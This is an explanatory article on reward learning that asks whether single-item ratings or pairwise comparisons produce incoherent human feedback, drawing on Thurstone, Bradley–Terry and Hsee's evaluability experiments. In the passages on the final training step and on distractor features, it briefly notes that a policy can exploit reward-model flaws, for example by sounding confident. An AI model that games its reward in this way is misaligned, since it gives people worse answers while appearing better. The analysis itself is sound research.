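# Single-Item Ratings and Pairwise Comparisons as Sources of Incoherence in Reward Learning

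## How ratings and comparisons become a reward, and what coherence requires

Reward learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, for instance to make a language model (an AI system that generates text) give helpful answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released. Annotators, the people who supply the judgements, work in one of two ways. In a single-item rating, an annotator scores one answer on its own, for example from 1 to 7 or with a thumbs up or down. In a pairwise comparison, she sees two answers together and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie.

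Single-item ratings and pairwise comparisons often rank the same answers differently. Training turns these judgements into a numerical reward, then adjusts the language model to make that reward as large as possible. If the judgements contradict one another systematically, the model may learn to exploit the contradictions instead of writing better answers. Researchers disagree about which method contributes more to the problem. Assessing that dispute requires knowing how the judgements are used in training and what it would mean for them to be consistent.

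### From judgements to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In this last step, researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule for producing answers.

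A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. It takes in a question and a single answer, so it scores answers one at a time whether it was trained on ratings or comparisons.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the goal of the last step as

average reward − τ × (divergence of the policy from the starting model)

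The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the model before this step, and τ sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves too far can exploit the reward model's flaws without giving better answers. For the same reason, Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective".

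### One task, two protocols, two losses

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used both protocols in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, a study of machine translation that included 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences. In the rating task, 16 people scored the translations singly, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In the comparison task, 14 people saw both translations of a sentence and picked the better one or "no preference". In one sentence, a speaker describes her work as an advocate for patients. One translation has "a patient woman" where the other has "the patient's lawyer". A rater could give the "patient woman" version a 2 without learning that a better one existed.

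To fit a reward model, developers choose a loss, a measure of how badly the model's numbers match the judgements, and adjust the model to make the loss small. For ratings the usual choice is the mean squared error:

loss = average of (score given − score predicted)²

If annotators gave an answer 4 on average and the model predicts 3.2, the squared error for that answer is 0.64. Kreutzer and colleagues first standardised each rater's scores, then averaged them across raters and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

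A comparison supplies no score to predict, only a winner. Write r(chosen) and r(rejected) for the numbers that the reward model gives to the two answers. The loss is then

loss = −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives both answers the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Comparisons therefore show how far apart answers are, but not how good they are in absolute terms. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes every item and the other dislikes every item. Ratings on a like/dislike scale would tell the two apart.

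Some annotation projects combine the two protocols. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators saw two answers to the same prompt and scored each on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness and other qualities. They then either chose one of six preference grades, ranging from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", or rejected both answers. Each score applies to a single answer, but the annotator gave it with both answers in view. Psychologists call judging options one at a time separate evaluation, and judging them side by side joint evaluation. Both can use the same response scale, so one cannot tell from a score of 4 alone which kind of evaluation produced it.

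In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons and treats ratings as secondary. Yet training on comparisons has no clear advantage in the resulting reward model. Wang and colleagues tested models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A model trained with squared error on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, compared with 91.5% for one trained on comparisons with the plain logistic loss and 92.7% for a variant that gives strong preferences more weight. Their best model used both kinds of data and reached 94.1%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two approaches on the same answers with many different starting models, and squared error gave much better results. However, the comparison data left out pairs that annotators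 could not tell apart, so the two approaches did not use exactly the same data.

The choice of loss should matter little if every answer has a fixed true score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that, in this case, a small squared error also limits how often a model misorders pairs. If each predicted score is close to the true score, the difference between two predicted scores is close to the true difference. If people's judgements do not come from such a score, the proof does not apply, and a model can fit the ratings well and still get the comparisons wrong.

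### A hidden quality behind both kinds of judgement

The idea of a fixed score behind noisy judgements goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two things repeatedly does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone concluded that a thing's perceived quality fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the frequency of each verdict to measure how far apart two typical values are. The method applied to lifted weights and to matters of taste such as the quality of handwriting.

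Thurstone distinguished five cases, which differ in how much they assume. Case V is the simplest and the most widely used. Let answer A have quality q(A) and answer B quality q(B), with a gap δ = q(A) − q(B) in favour of A. The derivation, which *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) sets out for judgements of image quality, runs as follows:

1. On any one occasion the annotator perceives each answer's quality plus some noise. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the same for both answers, and the noise on A is independent of the noise on B.
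2. She picks A if its perceived quality is higher, which is to say if the perceived difference is above zero.
3. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean is δ. The variances add up to 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2·σ.
4. A therefore wins with probability Φ(δ/(√2·σ)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose A has quality 3.3, B has quality 2.7 and the noise is 0.5. Then δ is 0.6, the ratio is about 0.85, and A wins 80% of the time. Researchers use the formula in reverse to estimate the gap from an observed 80%. This works only if people sometimes disagree, because the simple inverse formula gives an infinite gap when every judge picks the same item. *A practical guide* therefore advises experimenters to compare items close enough in quality that judges sometimes confuse them.

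The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, has the same structure with a slightly different curve:

P(A beats B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = logistic(r(A) − r(B))

Cattelan treats the two models as one family, in which either a normal or a logistic curve converts the difference in worth between two items into the chance that one beats the other. If A beats B 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap between their scores is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, because A wins four times as often as B. The loss for comparisons given earlier is minus the logarithm of the probability that the chosen item wins, so minimising it finds the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely.

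Thurstone's approach covers ratings as well, through what psychologists call the law of categorical judgement. The annotator again perceives quality plus noise, but now she places that value on a line cut into segments by thresholds, one segment for each point of the scale. With t(k) as the upper threshold of score k,

P(score is k or lower) = Φ((t(k) − q)/σ)

Take the same two answers, at 3.3 and 2.7, and suppose a score of 3 covers everything from 2.5 to 3.5. Each answer then gets a 3 about 60% of the time, and 3 is the most likely score for both, but A still wins a comparison 80% of the time. A tie in the ratings and a clear preference in the comparison can therefore come from the same perceptions, because the rating scale is too coarse to register the gap. Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them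 in 45.5% of cases. Ratings and comparisons contradict each other only if they favour opposite answers more often than noise would explain, so these ties are not contradictions.

Thresholds also differ between raters. A strict rater, for example, may require a better answer before giving a 4. A tendency to score everything lower or higher than others do is called a rater offset. This offset cancels in a comparison because the same person judges both answers.

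### Four conditions for coherence

Judgements are coherent if they could all have come from one stable ordering of the answers by quality. In economics, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms, including transitivity, acts as if maximising a single numerical utility. In his lecture, Lambert identifies this theorem as the justification for fitting a single-number reward, and he argues that human preferences satisfy almost none of its axioms. But the theorem concerns choices between gambles, and some of its axioms are needed only for gambles. Four conditions matter for ordering answers.

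Transitivity requires that if an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she prefers C to A instead, the three preferences form a cycle and no ranking fits them. Since judgements are noisy, researchers state the condition in probabilities. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the larger of the two figures. A result of 55% would meet only the weak condition. The Bradley–Terry model gives an exact probability by multiplying the odds. Odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 2 combine to 7 to 2, so A should beat C about 78% of the time.

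Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no model of this kind can produce a cycle in the weak sense. If the noise on every item is independent and has the same distribution, A beats B more than half the time exactly when A's underlying quality is higher, and qualities are numbers in a fixed order. Cycles become possible when the distributions differ, as four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron show. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, die B has six 3s, die C has two 6s and four 2s, and die D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability two-thirds. The dice are fair and rolled independently, and the cycle arises because their numbers have differently shaped distributions.

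Dominance requires that an answer at least as good as another in every respect, and better in one, is not ranked below it. Suppose two answers are identical except that one misspells a name. An annotator who gives the misspelled version a 5 on Monday and the corrected version a 4 on Tuesday has violated dominance, though she may never notice because she didn't see them together.

Procedure invariance requires that the preference order not depend on how annotators are asked. If annotators give A an average score of 4 and B a 3, they should not choose B when they compare the two. Psychologists have recorded such reversals between separate and joint evaluation. The condition also applies to smaller changes in method, such as replacing a seven-point scale with a thumbs up or down.

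The remaining condition is that an annotator's view of an answer should not depend on the other answers they have seen. It fails if a middling answer scores 4 after a run of poor ones and 3 after a run of excellent ones. Thurstone considered the same problem for comparisons. A judge in a generous mood may see both specimens as better than usual, while contrast with an unusually fine specimen can make the other look worse. He thought the contrast was slight enough to ignore for complicated things such as handwriting, though he offered this as a likely generalisation that experiments had yet to confirm. Case V relies on ignoring it.

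The two protocols are not equally exposed to these failures:

| Condition | Can single-item ratings break it? | Can pairwise comparisons break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | No, if each answer has one fixed score | Yes |
| Dominance | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure invariance | Yes, relative to another procedure | Yes, relative to another procedure |
| Independence from other items seen | Yes, through answers seen earlier | Yes, through the other answer in the pair or earlier pairs |

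The "no" in the table follows from arithmetic. If A has a score of 5, B a 4 and C a 3, then A ranks above C, however the rater chose the scores. The same is true of averages. The mean values of Efron's dice are 2.67 for A, 3 for B, 3.33 for C and 3 for D, so a table of average scores would place C first and A last and show no sign of a cycle, even though A beats B two times in three. The absence of cycles in ratings is therefore no evidence that the raters were more consistent than people who made comparisons. Comparisons also have a diagnostic use that ratings lack, because a repeated cycle shows directly that no single ordering fits the judgments.

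### Random error and systematic violation

A single cycle is weak evidence of incoherence, since noise alone can produce one. In the example where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 78%, the Bradley–Terry model holds, yet three independent judgements, one per pair, form a cycle 19% of the time. To show that transitivity fails in the population, researchers need enough repeated judgements of each pair to establish that the majority preferences themselves form a cycle.

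More data reduces random error in both protocols. If the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 independent ratings has a standard error of 0.1, and the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.05. If the better answer wins 80% of comparisons, a single judgement is wrong one time in five, while a majority of 25 independent judgements is wrong about four times in 10,000. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the squared error in estimated quality shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of judgements in both protocols. The errors differ only by a constant factor that depends on how noisy a single judgement is. If people score much more erratically than they choose, a numerical score loses any information advantage over a choice.

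Rater offsets fall between random and systematic error. Collecting more scores from the same strict rater doesn't remove her strictness, and if she scores A while a lenient colleague scores B, the scores may rank the two answers in the wrong order. Assigning many raters at random averages the offsets out, and standardising each rater's scores also removes them. When Kreutzer and colleagues standardised scores this way, agreement between raters rose from 0.23 to 0.28 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

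Position effects can be harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whichever answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The second answer also got the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of tasks compared with 33.9% for the first. Annotators scored with both answers in view, so the same bias could have affected these scores. If they had scored each answer separately, the difference would support the explanation that stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Showing each pair in random order would have turned any position bias into noise.

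No amount of data removes an error that nearly all annotators share. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.8 to the perceived quality of an answer, although it has nothing to do with correctness. Researchers call such a property a distractor feature. Annotators will then see a confident answer of quality 2.7 as a 3.5 and prefer it to a plainly written answer of quality 3.3. A reward model trained on ten judgements might still rank the two correctly by luck, but one trained on ten thousand will almost certainly rank them wrongly. Random error can also make a reward model score some answers too highly, and a policy may find those answers, but more data reduces this error. The bias towards confidence remains however many people developers ask, and the policy can use it to raise its reward on every question by sounding sure.

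## The view that rating answers one at a time creates the incoherence

Some errors that annotators share may come from seeing only one answer at a time. An annotator must then decide how good an answer is without knowing what a better or worse one would look like. On this view, she relies on what she can judge without a comparison, such as fluent prose or an obvious mistake, and gives too little weight to qualities that matter more. Her scores can then contradict the order she would choose if she saw the same answers together. Much of the evidence for this view comes from experiments on how students price consumer goods and from research on how examiners mark essays.

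### What people can judge in isolation

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and wrote down what they would pay for each, while the rest saw and priced only one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary (t = 7.11, p < .001). Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller, undamaged dictionary (t = 1.69, p = .1).

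Here t is the difference between the average prices divided by its standard error, and p is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. The preference for the smaller dictionary in separate evaluation is weakly supported, because its p of .1 is above the usual threshold of .05. The evidence for a change between the two conditions is much stronger (t = 4.56, p < .001). All the students answered with a price in dollars, so a difference in response scale cannot explain the change.

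Hsee's explanation depends on evaluability, meaning how well a person can tell whether a value of an attribute is good without something to compare it with. It runs as follows:

1. Two options differ on two attributes, and each option is better on one of them. The larger dictionary has more entries, and the smaller one is in better condition.
2. One attribute is hard to evaluate alone. Most students have no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The other attribute is easy, since anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.
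3. In separate evaluation, 10,000 entries and 20,000 entries make much the same impression. The condition of the cover therefore decides the price.
4. In joint evaluation, students can see that one dictionary has twice as many entries as the other. The number of entries gains influence, while the torn cover gains little, because students could already judge it.
5. If students care enough about the number of entries, the order reverses.

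The hypothesis also predicts the direction of any reversal. Joint evaluation should favour the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute, while separate evaluation should favour the option that is better on the easy-to-evaluate one.

An attribute can be hard to evaluate even if a person knows its exact value. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review of this research, gives the example of a traveller who hears that a hotel room costs $50. She knows what $50 is worth, but she can't say whether the room is cheap if she doesn't know local hotel prices.

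The review also includes an experiment that is close to a single-item rating task. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good) on her result in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one result, which was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Students who knew nothing about the distribution of results gave the lowest an average rating of 5.13 and the highest 5.84. Those who knew that the average result was 1,250 gave 4.56 and 6.84, and hardly distinguished between results on the same side of the average. Those who knew that results ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave 3.04 and 8.30. The same 300-point difference in exam results changed the average rating by less than one point when students knew nothing about the distribution, and by more than five points when they knew the range.

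Hsee had assumed which attribute was hard to evaluate in the dictionary experiment, but he measured this in his next one. He asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. After naming a salary, students who had seen only one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). Their ratings averaged 3.7 for the grade average and 2.1 for the number of programs. As the hypothesis predicts, separate evaluation favoured the candidate with better grades (t = 5.50, p < .001) and joint evaluation favoured the more experienced one, though the latter difference was weak (t = 1.65, p = .1).

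A later experiment, with 202 students and two CD players, made the reversal disappear. One player had less sound distortion (.003% against .01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Few people know whether .01% distortion is good. Hsee therefore told some of the students that most players ranged from .002% to .012%, so that a student who saw .01% on its own could tell that it was poor. The review by Hsee and colleagues gives the average prices:

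| Options | Seen separately | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: more experience / better grades | $26,800 / $32,700 | $33,200 / $31,200 |
| CD player, no range given: better sound / more discs | $212 / $256 | $228 / $204 |
| CD player, range given: better sound / more discs | $222 / $177 | $222 / $186 |

Once students knew the range, they preferred the player with better sound whether they saw one player or two. In an experiment with televisions, extra information created a reversal instead of removing one. Hsee gave 98 students ratings for picture clarity and for the warranty. No reversal occurred while both ratings were meaningless numbers, but one appeared when he explained that the warranty rating was a number of months. The students could then judge the warranty on its own, but still not the clarity.

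In each of the four experiments, one of the two preferences that make up the reversal is not significant at the .05 level. For the dictionaries and televisions it is the separate preference, and for the programmers and CD players it is the joint one. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the gap between two prices changes with whether people see the options separately or together, but weaker evidence that people hold opposite preferences in the two conditions.

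In the experiments, students who saw both items priced each one separately, yet their prices followed the joint pattern. This suggests that the incoherence comes from seeing an item alone, not from giving it a number. If the same is true of model answers, scores that annotators give with two answers in view, as in Wang and colleagues' study, should behave more like comparisons than like single-item ratings.

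### Less is better

A reversal shows that two procedures give conflicting results, but not which result is wrong. Someone may reasonably prefer a small, clean dictionary to a large, torn one. To show that separate evaluation causes mistakes, an experiment needs a pair in which one option is better by any standard.

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, used two sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces. Among 104 students, those who saw only one set offered an average of $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger (t = 3.91, p < .001). Those who saw both offered an average of $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger (t = 2.15, p < .05).

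The prices in separate evaluation violate the dominance condition. A buyer of the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have everything in the smaller set, plus six cups and a saucer, so no difference in taste can justify pricing the larger set nine dollars lower. Hsee's explanation is that students could not judge whether 24 or 31 intact pieces was a good number for a set but could easily see that a set with nine broken pieces was defective. Students who saw the sets side by side could check that the larger one contained everything in the smaller one, and they did not price it lower.

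He found the same pattern with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a large cup that was not full. Students who saw both offered $1.56 for the seven ounces and $1.85 for the eight.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated these experiments with 403 people. In separate evaluation, the effect appeared again but was smaller, at 0.76 standard deviations for the dinnerware (0.97 in the original) and 0.32 for the ice cream (0.74 in the original). The result in joint evaluation was less consistent. People still valued the larger serving of ice cream more, but the advantage of the larger dinnerware set was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23.

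*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk about this replication at the SIPS conference in Budapest, suggests that Hsee's mechanism may therefore be wrong. People who can see that one set contains the other ought to value the larger set more. The claim that separate evaluation distorts judgement holds up better, since the replication again found a large preference for the worse set, which side-by-side viewing again removed. But the replication gives little support to the further claim that people who see both options will reliably rank the better one first.

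### Standards that differ and drift

An annotator who scores a lone answer also needs a standard to score it against, and people's standards differ. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a 1969 report for Britain's National Union of Students in which five markers scored 50 essay papers on a 100-point scale. The marks for a given paper differed by 19 points on average. Some of that spread is random, and some is rater offset. Lunz, Stahl and Wright found significant differences in severity among judges who had all attended a three-hour training session, and concluded that no training could make judges equally severe.

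Standardising each rater's scores removes a fixed offset but not drift, a change in the rater's severity while she works. Congdon and McQueen found that ten of 16 examiners who marked writing over seven days were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. If an annotator becomes half a point stricter between Monday and Friday, an answer she scores on Friday can get a lower score than a slightly worse one from Monday, and subtracting her average for the week does not change their order.

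It is unclear how common drift is. Meadows and Billington call the evidence contradictory: some studies found large changes within days, while Lunz and O'Neil found that most judges kept the same level of severity for ten years. Even so, individual scores can vary a great deal. In a study at California State University, readers marked two essays on a six-point scale, then marked them again a year later without knowing they were repeats. They gave the same score in only 20% of cases, and the scores differed by three points or more in 17%.

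Slow drift matters less in comparisons because a judge assesses both scripts at about the same time and, as *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges* notes, her severity cancels out within a pair. Exam boards have become interested in comparison, but *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) points out that its use has grown, including in high-stakes tests, despite relatively little research.

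Rating scales also compress differences between answers near the top. Take the model of ratings from the previous section, with noise of 0.5 and a score of 5 for anything the annotator perceives as above 4.5. Suppose two answers have qualities of 5.0 and 5.6. The first gets a 5 about 84% of the time and the second about 99% of the time, so their average scores are 4.84 and 4.99, and a quality gap of 0.6 becomes a score gap of 0.15. In a pairwise comparison, the better answer would still win 80% of the time, as it would with the same quality gap anywhere else on the scale. This ceiling effect leaves so small a score gap that a modest rater offset or a little drift can reverse the order of the two answers, though the ceiling does not reverse it by itself. Lenient raters reach the ceiling sooner, and standardising their scores can't separate two answers that both received a 5.

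### Is any judgement absolute?

Raters who score answers one at a time still see them in some order, and the order affects the scores. Meadows and Billington describe an experiment by Hales and Tokar in which student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove this contrast effect by warning markers about it and asking them to sort the essays into broad categories before giving a final grade, but the effect was about as large as before. Hughes and Keeling then gave markers model essays to refer to, and the effect persisted. When Vaughan asked raters to think aloud, they repeatedly described an essay as better or worse than the previous one, although their task was to grade each essay by itself.

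Sequence effects appear with much simpler material too. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments in which people hear tones one at a time and identify each by its number in a set. People can easily tell neighbouring tones apart in pairs, but they can reliably identify only a handful when they hear them one at a time. For pitch, the limit is about 2.3 bits, equivalent to identifying five tones perfectly, and for the saltiness of a solution it is 1.7 bits, or about three levels. Once people can distinguish neighbouring tones, moving the tones further apart hardly helps, so the problem does not seem to lie in hearing.

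Stewart and colleagues argue that people have no lasting internal scale for such things. In their model, a person judges how far the present tone is from the previous one and adds that distance to the previous tone's number, which the experimenter has just told her. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps higher, she says 6. The model reproduces the common finding that responses lean towards the previous item and slightly away from earlier ones. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong sequence effects when people sorted single items into categories, a task that resembles giving a thumbs up or down.

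The psychologist Donald Laming went further in 2004, arguing that absolute judgement does not exist. In his view, every judgement compares one thing with another, and the comparison yields little more than their order. His earlier model of the tone experiments allowed people only five verdicts on an item relative to the one before: much less, less, equal, more and much more.

If Laming is right, a single-item rating is a comparison with something the developers did not choose. The annotator might compare the answer with the last one she read, with an imagined ideal, or with her idea of a typical answer to that kind of question. The developers get a score of 4 but no record of what she compared the answer with.

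An experiment in Hsee's 1998 paper shows how much the hidden standard can matter. He asked 83 students to rate, from 0 to 6, the generosity of a friend who had given them a gift. For some, the gift was a $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50. For others, it was a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500. The friend's average rating was 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat. Students apparently judged the scarf against other scarves and the coat against other coats, so the cheaper gift scored higher.

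Psychologists still dispute whether all judgement is relative. In *Is Absolute Identification Always Relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected that the model of Stewart and colleagues predicts people's choices well but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between tones, which they said the model could predict only by predicting other results less well. In *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart replied that the model predicts this improvement when researchers fit it to individual trials, though it underestimates the size. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews conceded that people need some long-term knowledge of the categories when items are unevenly spaced, but argued that this knowledge need not be an absolute scale. The two experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively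 difficult* provide further evidence against a purely relative account.

The case against single-item ratings requires only that earlier items affect later scores, not Laming's strongest claim. The marking experiments support this weaker claim directly, but they do not show which direction the effect would take for model answers. Essay markers shift a script's score away from those of the scripts before it, while people identifying tones shift their responses towards the previous tone. People in the tone experiments also usually learn the right response after each trial, whereas essay markers do not. Developers can limit the damage by showing each annotator the answers in a different random order, so that sequence effects add noise instead of favouring particular answers.

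### From dictionaries to model answers

Hsee asked students to price dictionaries and dishes. Whether his hypothesis also applies to a language model's answers depends on which qualities are hard to judge when each answer is rated alone.

The quality of an answer most like the number of entries in a dictionary is its completeness. An omission is hard to notice in a lone answer because nothing in the text points to it. Suppose a user asks what to check before buying a used car, and an answer lists eight sensible checks. An annotator who sees only this answer has little reason to think that eight is too few. If she sees it next to an answer with the same eight checks and four more, including whether the seller still owes money on the car, she can see what is missing.

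Accuracy fits the hypothesis less well. The students knew how many entries a dictionary had and lacked only a sense of whether the number was high. An annotator who reads that a treaty dates from 1648 may not know whether the date is right. In joint evaluation, she might see a second answer that gives 1658 and realize she needs to check the date, but she still wouldn't know which date is correct. If both answers contain the same error, comparing them won't reveal it.

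A reader can easily judge polish and spot visible faults, such as a spelling mistake, a broken table or a clumsy sentence, without seeing a second answer. The nearest evidence on how much these features influence a score comes from exam research. According to Meadows and Billington, Stewart and Grobe found that the teachers they studied responded mainly to an essay's length and its freedom from simple mechanical errors. Chase gave readers two essays based on the same text, both correct in spelling and grammar, and the one that was harder to read received lower marks.

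Experienced examiners seem to resist this better. In Massey's study of A-level English literature, a school-leaving exam in England, marks were unrelated to untidiness or to the accuracy of the prose. Longer answers got higher marks, but they may also have been better. The hypothesis would predict this difference between teachers and examiners. Hsee expected people in the ice cream trade to value the two servings correctly even in separate evaluation, because they know what a given amount is worth. An annotator who knows a subject well has a similar advantage, so the case against single-item ratings is weaker for expert annotators than for people who rate answers on unfamiliar topics.

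The dinnerware result also has a plausible counterpart. One answer might have eight correct steps, and a second might have the same eight, three more useful ones and a final step that breaks off mid-sentence. Seen alone, the second answer looks careless and may get the lower score, even though a reader would learn more from it and could ignore the broken step. Extra material can have this effect even when it isn't faulty. In four studies, Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people tend to average the parts of a bundle when they see it alone and add them up when they see two bundles together. On a résumé that lists a job at Goldman Sachs, a job at a railway credit union lowers the average but adds to the total. Similarly, a merely decent paragraph could lower the rating of an otherwise excellent answer.

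The comparison with dishes fails when a fault can mislead the reader. A buyer can throw away a broken saucer, but a reader who does not recognise a false statement may act on it. An annotator who scores a longer answer lower because it contains a dangerous error has not violated dominance, since the answer is worse in a respect that matters. The less-is-better effect is a sign of incoherence only if the flaw is harmless or easy to ignore.

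If the problem is a missing reference, developers could supply one without switching to comparisons. In the CD player experiment, one sentence about the range of distortion removed the reversal. Developers could similarly give annotators guidelines with sample answers for each score, or a list of points that a complete answer should cover. The list would directly address omissions. Sample answers are less certain to work, since model essays failed to stop contrast effects among essay markers.

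### Contradictions between groups of people

In Hsee's experiments, each student in separate evaluation saw only one item, so the prices of $32.69 for the smaller set of dishes and $23.25 for the larger one came from different students. Hsee accepts that "strictly speaking" the result does not violate dominance, because only the experimenter could see that one set was better. If incoherence means that one person holds contradictory preferences, these prices do not demonstrate it.

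The objection matters for theories of rationality, but much less for reward learning. Developers pool the scores of many annotators, and the reward model has no information about who gave which score. Under squared error, the best prediction for an item is its average score. A model trained on the separate prices for the dishes would therefore learn to value the smaller set $9.44 above the larger one, while a model trained on the joint prices would value the larger set $2.33 above the smaller. The pooled data break the dominance condition even though every student answered sensibly. Hsee randomly assigned students to versions of the questionnaire, so differences in their generosity would average out in a larger sample and the gap would remain.

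Reversals have also appeared when the same people judged both options one at a time, and so had the chance to be consistent. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White about a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. When participants saw the two settlements together, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When they rated them one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. This violates procedure invariance but not dominance, since people may care about fairness and the equal split is fairer.

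Annotation usually falls between separate and joint evaluation. Hsee and colleagues note that a person who judges items in sequence may remember the earlier ones and compare them, which brings the task closer to joint evaluation. An annotator who has scored 200 answers has a better idea of the usual range of quality than a student who has seen one dictionary. If those answers were to different questions, however, they help her less in noticing omissions, because they do not show her what this answer should have included. The effects are therefore likely to be smaller in annotation than in Hsee's experiments for general qualities such as clarity, but closer to the same size for completeness.

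Hsee also points out that people mostly consume things one at a time, so a separate rating isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from a joint one. A critic who compares two drafts of a novel may recommend the one that would be less enjoyable to readers, who will see only the published version. Users of a language model also tend to read one answer, so separate ratings may predict their satisfaction better than comparisons do. But satisfaction is a poor guide to what an answer leaves out. A car buyer may be pleased with a list of eight checks that doesn't mention unpaid loans, and then buy a car that the seller's bank can repossess.

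## The view that comparison creates the incoherence

On the opposing view, comparison creates the incoherence by changing what the annotator judges. A second answer gives her a reference that a lone answer lacks, but it also draws her attention to whatever differs between the two. Comparisons can form cycles, which scores cannot, and they can exaggerate differences that a user who reads one answer would never notice. A choice also records which answer won but not by how much, so a developer cannot tell a trivial improvement from a vital one.

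### A sensible rule that leads to cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who thinks intelligence matters far more than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, she prefers the one with the higher score. Otherwise she treats them as equally bright and prefers the more experienced one. The rule seems reasonable, but it fails with three applicants like these:

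| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X and Y are only 3 points apart, so she ignores the difference and prefers X for his experience. For the same reason, she prefers Y to Z. But X and Z are 6 points apart, which is too much for her to ignore, so she prefers Z to X, and the three preferences form a cycle. An annotator might treat accuracy the same way, overlooking one doubtful detail in the clearer of two answers but not two.

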